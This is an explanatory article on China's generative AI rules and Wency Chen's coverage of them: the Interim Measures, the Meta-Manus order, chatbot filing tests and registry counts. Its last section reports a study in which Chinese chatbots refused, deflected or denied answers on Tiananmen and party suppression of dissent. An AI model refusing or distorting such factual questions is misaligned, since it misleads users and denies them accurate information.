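# Wency Chen's reporting on China's generative AI rules

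## Wency Chen and the regulator she covers

Wency Chen is a technology reporter at the South China Morning Post (SCMP), an English-language daily newspaper in Hong Kong. She covers the Chinese technology industry, including how Beijing regulates generative AI, which produces new text, pictures, sound or video. *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that in 2021 and 2022 China became the first country to put detailed, binding rules on some of the most common uses of AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, is responsible for most of the rules on public-facing AI. Its main text on chatbots and similar services, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, took effect on 15 August 2023.

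Chen studied at Columbia Journalism School and reported on New York's public schools, art exhibitions, LGBTQ+ rights and Asian immigrants before she turned to technology, according to her biography at KrASIA, an English-language site on Asian business and technology. She worked for the site from Beijing. Her articles there include one from late 2019 on Huawei's phone shipments and one on the stalled American ban on TikTok, published in the weeks before Joe Biden took office. She later moved to the SCMP.

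Four articles she wrote for the South China Morning Post in one week of May 2026 give an idea of her range. On 7 May she reported that Samsung would stop selling home appliances in mainland China, and the next day she wrote about Chinese suppliers of optical fibre for AI data centres. On 11 May she wrote about an index of national strength in AI for the life sciences, in which China came third. On 13 May she covered ByteDance's plans to make money from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user.

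None of the four concerns a government rule. Few articles on the CAC's own rules can be confirmed as Chen's from their bylines, and colleagues wrote or presented some of the paper's main coverage of them. Xinmei Shen, for example, explained the draft rules for generative AI on the South China Morning Post's podcast, in *Who makes the rules for AI chatbots?*. Chen's clearest contribution on AI regulation in 2026 is a joint report about a different regulator.

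### The order on Manus

Manus is an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports without step-by-step instruction. Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind it, began in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. According to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, the start-up launched the agent in March 2025 and rebranded itself as a Singapore company that summer while laying off staff in China. Meta bought the company on 29 December 2025.

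China's Ministry of Commerce soon said it would review the purchase under its rules on technology exports, data transfers and foreign investment, Quartz reported. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's top economic planner, issued a one-line prohibition on 27 April 2026. The NDRC said it would "prohibit foreign investment in Manus in accordance with laws and regulations" and required the parties to withdraw from the transaction, Crellin (2026) reported for the German broadcaster DW in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

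The decision came from a specialised office at the NDRC. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, identifies it as the office of the working mechanism for foreign investment security review, which operates under measures in force since 2021. Zhou, a Beijing lawyer, thinks this was probably the first publicly reported use of those measures to prohibit a foreign acquisition in Chinese AI. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the authorities had also never before used them to order that a completed deal be undone.

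Coco Feng and Vincent Chow reported the order in the South China Morning Post. The next day, Feng, Chen and Chow asked in the same paper how Beijing could enforce it. Analysts they consulted thought that unwinding the purchase could be "time-consuming", "complex" and "difficult" because the deal was so far along. Roughly four months had passed since the announcement, and in that time Manus had given Meta's employees accounts with unlimited usage.

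Manus's staff had already moved into Meta's Singapore offices, according to *Xi tests China's reach by blocking Meta deal that's already done*, a Bloomberg article in the Miami Herald. It noted that Meta had little or no business in China, which gave Beijing less leverage over Meta. The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, adds that Meta had built the technology into its own systems and that Manus's investors, including the American venture firm Benchmark, had received their returns. A reversal therefore had to undo both the payouts and the integration. Beijing gave Meta several weeks to restore all Chinese assets and remove any transferred data and technology, with possible penalties if it failed. Several earlier Asian investors, including Tencent, planned to cooperate.

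The unwinding took longer than that, but it went ahead. In June Meta cut Manus off from its internal data systems and barred its own employees from using Manus tools for internal work, Quartz reported. On 11 August Manus told users that it would delete data that "certain users" had generated since the day of the acquisition, and gave them until 23 August to make copies. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) also reported that the company was returning to independent operation. The analysts had been right about the difficulty, but the outcome favoured Beijing on the question of authority, because an American buyer and a Singapore-registered company both complied with a Chinese order within four months. The state-run China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) described the result as a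 "rare unwinding" of a cross-border technology deal.

The CAC did not conduct the review or issue the order. Its rules govern what an AI service may offer the Chinese public, whereas the NDRC's security review governs which foreigners may own the developer, so a company that meets one set of requirements may still fail the other. The two bodies do work together, and the law firm White & Case lists the NDRC among the agencies that jointly issued the Interim Measures.

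### How the CAC makes a rule

The CAC is both a state agency and a Communist Party office. Under its second name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, it serves a party commission that Xi Jinping chairs, so it answers to the party leadership more directly than an ordinary ministry does. Its interest in AI grew out of its older job of controlling online content. Sheehan traces the first of its algorithm rules to Toutiao, a news app whose software chose stories for each reader, which weakened the party's control over what news people saw.

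The CAC usually issues the first public draft of a rule alone and opens it for comment. Other ministries also sign the final text, which takes effect weeks or months later. The dates below for the first two rules come from Sheehan, and the draft and release dates for the third come from Jia and Wang (2023).

| Rule | Draft | Final text | In force | Bodies that joined the CAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
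| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | Industry and information technology, public security, market regulation |
| Deep synthesis (AI-generated or AI-altered media) | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | Industry and information technology, public security |
| Interim Measures | April 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | NDRC, education, science and technology, and others |

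Final rules have come out about three to ten months after their drafts, and the contents can change a good deal in between. Jia and Wang, writing on the day the Interim Measures came out, found that they were much more supportive of industry than expected and relaxed many of the April draft's restraints. An article about a draft is therefore a poor guide to what companies will eventually have to do.

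The final text doesn't settle everything either. The deep synthesis rule required a digital watermark in all generated or edited content, but the requirement wasn't clear until a technical standard clarified it in 2023. Standards bodies also publish their own guidance. Barbara Li, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, describes AI ethics guidelines from the National Cybersecurity Standardization Technical Committee that cover a system from development to deployment.

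Much of the content of China's AI rules is shaped before any draft appears. Sheehan finds that Xi and other leaders set priorities, but mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies supply most of the substance, contrary to the common picture of edicts from the top. In 2020 a magazine article described how delivery apps' algorithms were putting riders in danger. The public outcry led regulators, within a year, to include protections for workers whose schedules are set by algorithms in the draft rules on recommendation algorithms. Companies also steered regulators away from the word "deepfakes" and towards the blander "deep synthesis".

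This way of working produces separate rules for separate technologies rather than one general law. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* calls this approach "piecemeal". A reporter therefore has a steady supply of drafts, final texts and standards to cover, each of which may change the one before it.

### What a daily report can draw on

A news article on a Chinese rule naturally starts with the official notice, which may be many pages long or, as with Manus, a single line. Reporters then ask the companies for comment. Neither Meta nor Manus immediately replied to Feng and Chow on the day of the order, which is common when a company is still working out its position with a regulator.

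State media are another source. In March 2026, Coco Feng reported in the South China Morning Post on a China Central Television undercover investigation into people who plant false information online so that chatbots will repeat it. Such coverage sometimes helps prepare for regulation. At other times, Sheehan notes, prominent state outlets are explaining a decision that officials have already made. It is hard for a reporter to tell which is happening when the coverage appears.

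Outside analysts and unnamed officials fill some of the gaps. In an SCMP article on the 2023 draft, republished in Malaysia by The Star (2023), several officials spoke anonymously of the government's concern about challenges to its governance. Alfred Wu, a public policy scholar at the National University of Singapore, said more bluntly that Beijing's chief worry was challenges to the regime. Wu could say so under his own name because he was interpreting events from outside. His comment is useful to readers, but it is not evidence of what officials said to one another.

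Most of the bargaining between ministries, and between regulators and companies, is not public. Sheehan could reconstruct part of it only by working backwards from the finished texts through years of articles and policy debate, and he published more than two years after the first draft. In the Manus case, not even the official reasoning is public. The NDRC's one-line statement named no particular risk, though news reports say Beijing acted on national security grounds, which fits the procedure the NDRC used. Some details of Meta's side emerged in June, when Bloomberg obtained an internal company memo.

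### The paper's owner

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing group, has owned the SCMP since 2016. It also develops Qwen, one of China's most popular AI assistants, so it must follow the rules that Chen and her colleagues report on. Alibaba also has a say in technical standards. The University of Hong Kong (HKU) cites a December 2024 SCMP article that lists the company among the industry members of a new national AI standards committee.

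The *South China Morning Post* describes its journalism as "independent" in a profile reproduced on ChinaFile's page *South China Morning Post*, last updated in July 2016. Joseph Tsai, then Alibaba's executive vice-chairman, was more combative in answering critics. He said that the fear of compromised editorial independence "reflects a bias of its own", according to the encyclopedia article *South China Morning Post*. He argued that the world needed a plurality of views on China and that Western news organisations saw the country only through the lens of communist rule. Tsai was defending Alibaba's right, as the paper's owner, to hold a different view of China, and he did not explain in these remarks what would protect a reporter whose article hurt the company.

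The SCMP covers its owner's troubles with regulators. Podchaser's listing for the paper's *Inside China* podcast includes episode notes that mention the record fines on Alibaba and disclose that the company owns the paper. Chen has worked on one such story. On 17 April 2026 she, Ji Siqi and Coco Feng reported that the market regulator had fined seven e-commerce and food delivery platforms more than 3.6 billion yuan (about US$527 million) for failing to check food vendors' licences. Feng's follow-up in the SCMP four days later named Alibaba among the platforms' operators.

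## The 2023 rules and the demand for core socialist values

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Chinese companies hurried to build their own chatbots. On 11 April 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft of 21 articles to govern them. The public had until 10 May to comment, according to *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (Sun and Zeng, 2023). The preamble to the official text, the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), shows that the CAC approved the rules at a meeting on 23 May, less than two weeks after comments closed. Six other bodies also agreed to them. The final version, dated 10 July, has 24 articles and the word "interim" in its title.

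Officials explained their reasons in a question-and-answer sheet, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*. They cited Xi's instruction to the Politburo to value the development of general AI, build an environment for innovation and guard against risks. They also said the technology had brought false information, violations of personal data rights, weak data security and bias.

Chen has no confirmed byline on an article about either version. Her colleague Jane Cai wrote the SCMP's well-known April 2023 article on the draft, *AI developers must 'learn to dance with shackles on'*. It includes a Tsinghua University academic's list of four areas of risk for China: technical, economic, social and political.

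### What changed between April and July

Both versions have been fully translated into English. *Translation* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) is an English version of the draft for DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, includes the website China Law Translate's English version of the final rules, titled *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

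| Subject | Draft of 11 April | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Article 2: research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the mainland public | Article 2: services to the mainland public only |
| Output | Article 4: must be true and accurate | Article 4: providers take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Article 7: providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Article 7: providers take effective measures to improve it in these respects |
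| Users' identity | Article 9: providers must require real identity information | No such requirement; under Article 9 providers sign an agreement with registered users |
| Correcting a model | Article 15: filter banned content, and within three months retrain the model or take similar steps so that it does not recur | Article 14: stop and remove illegal content promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities; no three-month limit |
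| Penalties where other laws set none | Article 20: warnings and correction orders; in serious cases, suspension or termination and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Article 21: warnings and correction orders; in serious cases, suspension, with no fine |

The most important change is in scope. In the DigiChina translation, the draft covers research and development even when nothing is offered to the public. The Chinese sentence is less clear, and a lawyer could read it as covering only people who develop or use these products to serve the public. The final text clearly excludes companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use generative AI, as long as they do not offer it to the mainland public. A manufacturer can therefore use a model internally without meeting any of these duties, although China's data and cybersecurity laws still apply to it. A company that offers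 a service to the public through a programming interface, which lets other software use its model, counts as a provider.

No developer could meet the draft's standard of accuracy, because a language model composes its answers from patterns in its training data and sometimes produces fluent falsehoods. The final text requires developers to make an effort to be accurate, and the requirement varies with the type of service, so a tool for writing fiction need not meet the standard of one that answers medical questions. Angela Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describes this as a move from strict liability towards a standard closer to negligence. Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, also thinks that removing the three-month deadline spared companies a potentially immense burden, because training a large model costs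 so much.

Article 14 dropped some of the draft's duties for providers but added others, including a requirement to report illegal output to the authorities. The draft required providers to suspend or end service to users who broke the law or violated business ethics or social morality, for example through spam or online hype. The final version covers only illegal activity and lets providers choose a milder response, such as a warning or limits on some functions, but they must also keep records of what the user did and report it.

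The final text dropped the draft's clause on real identities. This did not give users a right to anonymity, because the clause had rested on the Cybersecurity Law, which stayed in force. The draft also barred providers from profiling users based on what they typed. The final text has no such ban, though it does forbid collecting unnecessary personal information. The duty to prevent addiction and over-reliance, which had applied to all users, now applies only to minors.

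Dropping the fine is weaker evidence of leniency than it looks. The maximum was 100,000 yuan, or US$13,824 according to an AFP explainer published by the Hong Kong Free Press (Teng, 2023), which a large technology company would hardly notice. Suspending a popular chatbot would hurt the company far more, and the regulators kept that power. They can also still impose the penalties in the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

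### Article 4

Article 4 sets out what generative AI may not produce and how its makers must behave. The first of its five parts requires services to uphold core socialist values. It bans content that incites subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system, endangers national security and interests, harms the country's image, incites separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also bans the promotion of terrorism, extremism and ethnic hatred, along with violence, obscenity and "fake and harmful information".

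The government softened this part less than the rest. It dropped the draft's ban on content that might upset the economic or social order, but it added national security, the country's image and social stability to the list. The draft's version applied to providers of generative AI, and the final one also applies to users. Two changes favour developers. The list now refers to content that laws and administrative regulations already prohibit, and "false information" has become "false and harmful information", which suggests that a harmless mistake isn't a breach.

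The second part requires effective measures against discrimination at every stage, from designing the algorithm and choosing training data to running the service. A Chinese copy of the Measures, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2024), lists ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation and health. The draft did not list health. It did have a separate word for race, which the Chinese text now omits, although the English translation still includes race.

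Under the third part, providers must respect intellectual property, business ethics and trade secrets, and may not use their advantages in algorithms, data or platforms for monopoly or unfair competition. Angela Zhang points out that the Measures never define infringement in the processing of training data. A developer who trains a model on copyrighted books must therefore wait for courts or lawmakers to decide whether that is lawful. The fourth part protects other people's health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy and personal information. The fifth contains the softened duty on accuracy and a duty on transparency.

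The core socialist values are a list of twelve that the Communist Party adopted at its 2012 congress. Four are goals for the nation (prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony), four are for society (freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law), and four are for the individual citizen (patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness).

The twelve core socialist values are abstract nouns that give a developer little to work with. The party interprets several of them in its own way, so developers can't safely rely on the ordinary meaning of "democracy" or "freedom". The values also don't settle how a chatbot should treat a particular question. If a student asks for the main arguments in favour of multi-party elections, a neutral summary might count as information or as an attack on the socialist system, and the Measures give no guidance on whether a refusal would be better. To train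 and test a model, engineers need examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers and a tolerable rate of failure. Article 4 contains neither, and developers later had to look for them in the technical standard behind the safety tests. The list of banned content is easier to use because Chinese internet companies had years of experience filtering such material.

Three days after the draft appeared, Irene Zhang (2023) asked in *China's New AI Regulations* whether the rules could be enforced at all. Her article, for the newsletter ChinaTalk, was subtitled "Let's just treat it as a beautiful vision for humanity." A vague rule can still harm the companies under it, because a regulator can use a broad phrase to object to an answer that nobody thought to ban in advance, and a cautious company will block more than it has to. Angela Zhang quotes a joke about this from people in China's technology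 industry, that they had to teach machines "not only how to speak, but also how not to speak". She connects it with the clause on socialist values, but the article she cites for it dates from February 2023, two months before the draft, so the industry evidently expected the demand.

Article 4 of the draft requires the content that a model generates to reflect core socialist values. Article 7, on training data, requires lawful sources, respect for intellectual property and personal information, and accuracy. Some later accounts make the draft stricter than it was. According to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, officials first wanted all training data to reflect core socialist values. That would have been much harder to comply with. Developers can filter a model's answers, but early Chinese models drew on foreign open-source systems whose training material included Reddit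 and Wikipedia, and developers could hardly have made all of that material conform to the party's values.

### Censorship and industrial policy

Many foreign readers saw the Measures mainly as an extension of censorship to a new medium, and several clauses support that view. Article 4 bans certain content, and Article 9 makes providers responsible as producers of online information, so a company answers for its chatbot's words as a publisher would. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing only from services with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity, whereas the draft required them from every service offered to the public. Article 20, which was not in the draft, lets the CAC have other agencies take technical measures against foreign services that break Chinese rules. Zou and Zhang, scholars in Sydney and Beijing, also find that the Measures are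 particularly concerned with the safety and security of content.

Jeremy Daum, a senior fellow at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, took the opposing view, based on the changes since April. He wrote on his blog, China Law Translate, that many of the strictest controls "now yield significantly to another factor", the development of the AI industry. He accepted that the draft had aimed partly at keeping censors in control. AFP's Teng reported that Daum thought the shift might mean Beijing believed it had to remain competitive in an AI race. The table above supports his claim about how the rules changed between the two texts.

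Angela Zhang goes further, arguing that the Measures offer the Chinese public little protection and serve above all to signal to investors, officials and judges that the leadership wants AI to grow. Article 3 is some of her best evidence, since it gives development and security equal weight and provides for "tolerant and cautious" regulation. Article 6 encourages shared computing power and public training data. The final text also lists the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, which promotes innovation, as one of its legal bases. Zhang sees the NDRC and the ministries of science and industry, which co-signed the text, as a counterweight to the CAC.

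She infers that the ministries bargained hard over the text. They had time to do so in the seven weeks between the CAC's approval in May and the joint release in July, but the dates do not show who asked for which change. Companies probably influenced the text too. Alice Zhu, a Hong Kong lawyer who has represented the SCMP's owner, Alibaba, told The New York Times that some influential technology companies had successfully lobbied for changes to draft policies.

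Zhang's argument is strongest on the costs of building AI and weakest on speech, since she herself writes that the Measures primarily target content moderation and expects leniency in other areas. Her most important example, the exemption for services that the public cannot use, is compatible with censorship, because a model kept inside a laboratory does not expose the public to forbidden views. The government kept control over what chatbots show the public and mostly relaxed requirements that did not threaten that control.

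Her claim of leniency also depends on how the rules are enforced, not only on their wording. In August 2023 she told AFP that China's legislation fell between the European Union's, which she called the most stringent, and the United States', the most lenient. By 2024, although the Measures had not changed, she was arguing that China's lenient approach might give its companies a short-term advantage over both European and American rivals. Her later assessment includes a forecast of how agencies and courts would behave, and more recent events count against a general easing. According to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), enforcement of China's AI rules intensified in 2026 because of labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors.

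### The laws above the Measures

The Interim Measures are departmental rules, which rank below laws passed by the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, and below regulations of the State Council, its cabinet. They do not appear to have been amended since 2023. But in October 2025 the NPC's standing committee revised a law that ranks above them, the Cybersecurity Law, with effect from 1 January 2026. The revision added an article on AI that commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to strengthening ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision.

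The new article is a statement of policy and does not replace the duties in the Measures. The revision also raised some of the Cybersecurity Law's penalties. Because Article 21 of the Measures applies that law's penalties, a chatbot provider can face heavier fines without any change to the Measures.

China may still pass a comprehensive AI law. The NPC included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Scholars have written their own drafts, which have no official status. One, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would create a dedicated AI regulator and require licences for high-risk uses. Another, from the China University of Political Science and Law, would regulate AI according to risk and govern advanced systems more closely. Either would move Chinese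 law away from its current focus on the content AI produces for the public.

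## How chatbots are registered and released, 2023 to 2026

Baidu, China's leading search company, opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August 2023, sixteen days after the Interim Measures took effect. SenseTime, Zhipu AI and Baichuan opened theirs the same day. Ben Jiang reported for the SCMP in *Baidu, SenseTime open AI chatbots to the public* that the companies had removed the "invite-only" or "beta testing" labels from their products. Ernie Bot topped Apple's App Store chart of free apps within 12 hours, according to Dong (2023) of the technology site TechNode.

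In China, a company must submit a security assessment and receive clearance before it releases a chatbot, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn explained at the time. Most countries don't require this. For a chatbot like Ernie Bot, the Chinese process now involves two separate filings, several sets of test questions and a review at two levels of the CAC.

### From the developer to the public list

A developer has to file if its service has public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity. A 2018 CAC rule applies the phrase to forums, chat groups, live streams and other services that let people speak in public or organise joint action. A chatbot that answers one person at a time doesn't obviously fit that description, but in practice the test covers a wide range of services. The registered tools in WIRED's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom* include homestay management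 tools, patent-drafting software and assistants for power grids. Some of these developers may have filed only out of caution. The developer of a general-purpose public chatbot has to assume that it must file.

The algorithm filing, the older of the two procedures, began with the 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms. The deep synthesis rule extended it to software that generates text, images or sound. Under that rule, both the companies that supply the technology and those that offer the service must file, according to the law firm Han Kun.

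The CAC released the first thirty entries in its algorithm registry in August 2022, including algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found that the public versions of the entries usually ran to one page and contained almost nothing of substance. The social media platform Weibo, for instance, described its list of trending searches as the sum of three kinds of popularity multiplied by an "interaction rate coefficient".

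Companies give the CAC more information than it publishes. Sheehan and Du examined screenshots in the registry's user manual and found that companies must name each training dataset, give its source, and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. Companies must also upload a security self-assessment, which stays confidential. Sheehan and Du saw no sign that companies had to hand over their algorithms or code. They also doubted that the CAC had the expertise to understand everything it received, citing a report of a meeting at which ByteDance's staff "had to rely on a mix of metaphors and simplified language".

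The second procedure, the generative AI filing, comes from the Interim Measures and requires a more demanding safety assessment, with numerical criteria for the broad requirements of Article 4. China's cybersecurity standards committee set out these criteria in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Ernie Bot was released in 2023, before either document.

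The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are breaches of core socialist values, nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in services where mistakes are dangerous, such as medical advice. The developer, or an assessor it hires, prepares three banks of questions and tests the model on a sample from each.

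| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

A model can therefore give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. The third bank covers China's political system, history and culture, among other subjects, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about politics. In a separate test of the training data, reviewers read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable.

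The developer submits the results to the CAC's provincial office, which forwards the application to the central CAC for a final decision. WIRED describes this process, and the 31 risks, as part of the algorithm registry, but lawyers at Fangda Partners treat the algorithm filing and the generative AI filing as separate. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *China Trends and Developments*, call the arrangement "dual filing". The algorithm filing goes to the central CAC, and the generative AI filing starts with the provincial office. A chatbot that also searches the web and ranks the results needs algorithm filings for those functions too.

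According to Yin and colleagues, the two filings together require a developer to disclose how it manages risk, protects data, keeps records, moderates content and provides for human oversight. The CAC tends to examine products more closely if they depend on foreign software or servers. Those suppliers are outside Chinese jurisdiction, and their systems often lack controls on sensitive content and mechanisms to promote "positive energy", the party's phrase for uplifting material.

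Once the central CAC accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public list, which it has kept online since April 2024. The company must then display the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

Services that skip the procedure risk removal, especially if they have many users or produce illegal content. Yin and colleagues note that the founder of Alien Chat, an AI service, faces criminal prosecution. That case concerns pornographic content the service generated, so it tells us more about how seriously the authorities take a chatbot's output than about the penalty for operating without a registration number.

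A filing doesn't protect every feature of a product from later rules. Chen has no confirmed byline on the filing system or the first launches, but she has reported on the withdrawal of a feature. In *Are we human?*, Chen (2026) wrote on 5 July that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen were disabling customised AI agents, ten days before new rules on humanlike AI services took effect. ByteDance and Alibaba were both among the first companies to complete a generative AI filing.

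### The shorter route for apps

Many companies don't train their own model but build products on someone else's through a programming interface. If that model's filing is already complete, the company only has to register its app with the local office of the CAC.

In March 2025, Baptista reported for Reuters that Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind Manus, had completed the registration China requires of generative AI apps for its assistant Monica. Baptista called this an important regulatory hurdle.

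Only developers who leave the model unchanged can use the shorter route. Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reports that the capital had 201 filed models in January 2026. Companies had developed 92 independently and made the other 109 by fine-tuning a registered model, which means training it further on their own data. The fine-tuned models count as national filings even though each derives from a model already on the list. Beijing counted another 147 apps separately.

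### Approval or registration

Chinese officials call the national procedure *bei'an* (filing) and the local one *dengji* (registration). English-language reporters often translate both as "registration", and many call *bei'an* "approval".

Press reports disagree on whether the national procedure is registration or approval. TMTPost's *Green Light Given to 11 AI Large Models in China* (2023) said that China had adopted a registration system "instead of approvals". Two months later, Ye's Reuters article *China approves over 40 AI models for public use* described the same procedure as an approval process. Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on Apple's phones, has been called both registered and approved. In July 2026, Sellers's *Apple Intelligence has been registered for use in China* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the regulator had registered it. In October, the state-run China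 Daily called it approved in the headline *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026).

"Filing" is the correct legal term, but "approval" is closer to what happens. A true filing would only inform the regulator, whereas the CAC can reject an application, and the company must wait for its answer before releasing the product. But "approval" can suggest that the state vouches for a product's quality, and companies have reason to encourage that reading. Dong reported that Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, told investors in August 2023 that the government "has increasingly recognized" Ernie Bot. The test questions measure whether a chatbot gives acceptable answers and refuses the questions it should, so they are a poor guide to how capable it is.

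### More than a thousand services

The earliest counts came from the press and company announcements. Dong reported 11 companies in the first batch, while KrASIA's *Baidu’s Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch* reported eight products. TMTPost put the total at about 20 in November 2023. In January 2024, Ye cited a figure of more than 40 from the state-backed Securities Times and noted that the government had not disclosed an exact list.

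These early figures were probably too low. The CAC had 302 services on file at the end of 2024, of which 238 were new that year, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. That leaves 64 from 2023, well above the newspapers' count even with the 14 models added in January.

In August 2024, Ben Jiang reported 188 models in the SCMP article *More than 600 million on mainland now use LLMs*. A vice-minister at the CAC put the number at "more than 180" that month, according to TechNode. The list then grew faster, reaching 346 services, including DeepSeek, by the end of March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). Three months later it had 439, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025). MLex's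 *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that the CAC added 446 services over the whole of 2025, more than in all previous years combined.

Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* counts 48 new services in two months early in 2026. The pace then more than doubled, to 120 in May and June, according to TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports another 124 in July and August, including seven in a new category, services that run on the phone itself. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives the latest totals, as of 31 October 2026.

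| Date | Services or models filed nationally | Apps registered locally | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | About 20 | No figure | TMTPost |
| January 2024 | More than 40 | No figure | Ye |
| August 2024 | 188 | No figure | Jiang |
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 | Digital Policy Alert |
| 30 June 2025 | 439 | 233 | MLex |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 | Digital Policy Alert |
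| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 | TMTPost |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | Yicai |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

Every app in the second column runs on a model from the first, and popular models serve many apps, so adding the columns to get a total of 2,200 AI models in China would count the same technology repeatedly. The 1,245 entries in the first column also include fine-tuned versions of other models, which make up more than half of the total if the rest of the country resembles Beijing. Journalists who wrote "models" in 2024 and "services" in 2026 were following the same list, but a reader could easily think the CAC had changed what it counts.

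Beijing Daily counted Beijing's filed models and registered apps together and claimed they made up 35 percent of the national total. The share is about 29 percent based on the CAC's figures for the end of 2025, so the newspaper was probably using an older national total.

TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026) counts locally registered apps, which belong in the second column, although its title reads like a report on national filings. Yicai's Chinese headline for the same batch makes this clear by using *dengji*. The algorithm registry is separate and lists algorithms, so a single product may need several entries.

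Reported user numbers are also inconsistent. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, cited more than 600 million users in August 2024, while his vice-minister gave 564 million registered users the same month. The national figure had passed 700 million by November 2026, according to *China ya registra 1.245 servicios de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2026), the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's version of a Spanish news agency report. But in January, Beijing Daily had already reported 1.439 billion registered users for the capital's models alone, roughly one for every person in China, so that total must count many people several times.

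The number of registered apps is now growing faster than the number of filed services. In September and October 2026, registered apps increased by 31 percent and filed services by 12 percent. The lighter procedure probably explains part of the gap, and far more companies can build on a model than can train one.

### How the chatbots answer political questions

In *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts*, S. Zhang (2025) asked three Chinese chatbots (DeepSeek, Doubao and Ernie Bot) and two American ones (ChatGPT and Claude) the same questions. The questions covered political dissent, territorial disputes, censorship and surveillance, and US-China relations. Zhang classified each answer by its tone, its framing and whether the chatbot replied, refused or changed the subject.

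Four of the questions were about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Eleven of the Chinese chatbots' twelve responses to these were refusals or attempts to change the subject. In the twelfth, DeepSeek answered a question about differing views of the events by praising the party's development goals. ChatGPT and Claude answered all four questions and gave death toll estimates ranging from the official Chinese count of 241 to 10,000 in Western diplomatic cables.

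Whether a chatbot refused depended on more than the subject. The Chinese chatbots replied at length and favourably when asked how Xi had contributed to China's rise, but declined to answer when asked why he was consolidating so much power. All three replied to a question about the party's suppression of dissent, but they disputed the question. DeepSeek said the party restricts dissent only when it threatens stability or security, Doubao treated the premise as misinformation, and Ernie Bot denied any suppression.

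One would expect this pattern from developers who must pass both a refusal test and a test against refusing too much. Zhang attributes it largely to regulation, but the experiment can't establish that, because the two groups of chatbots differ in much more than the rules they operate under. Their developers trained them on different mixtures of text, and the Chinese-language internet had been censored for decades before anyone trained a model on it. A chatbot trained on such text might praise the party without being instructed to. Zhang also found that the American chatbots sometimes showed a negative attitude towards China, so they are not a neutral baseline.

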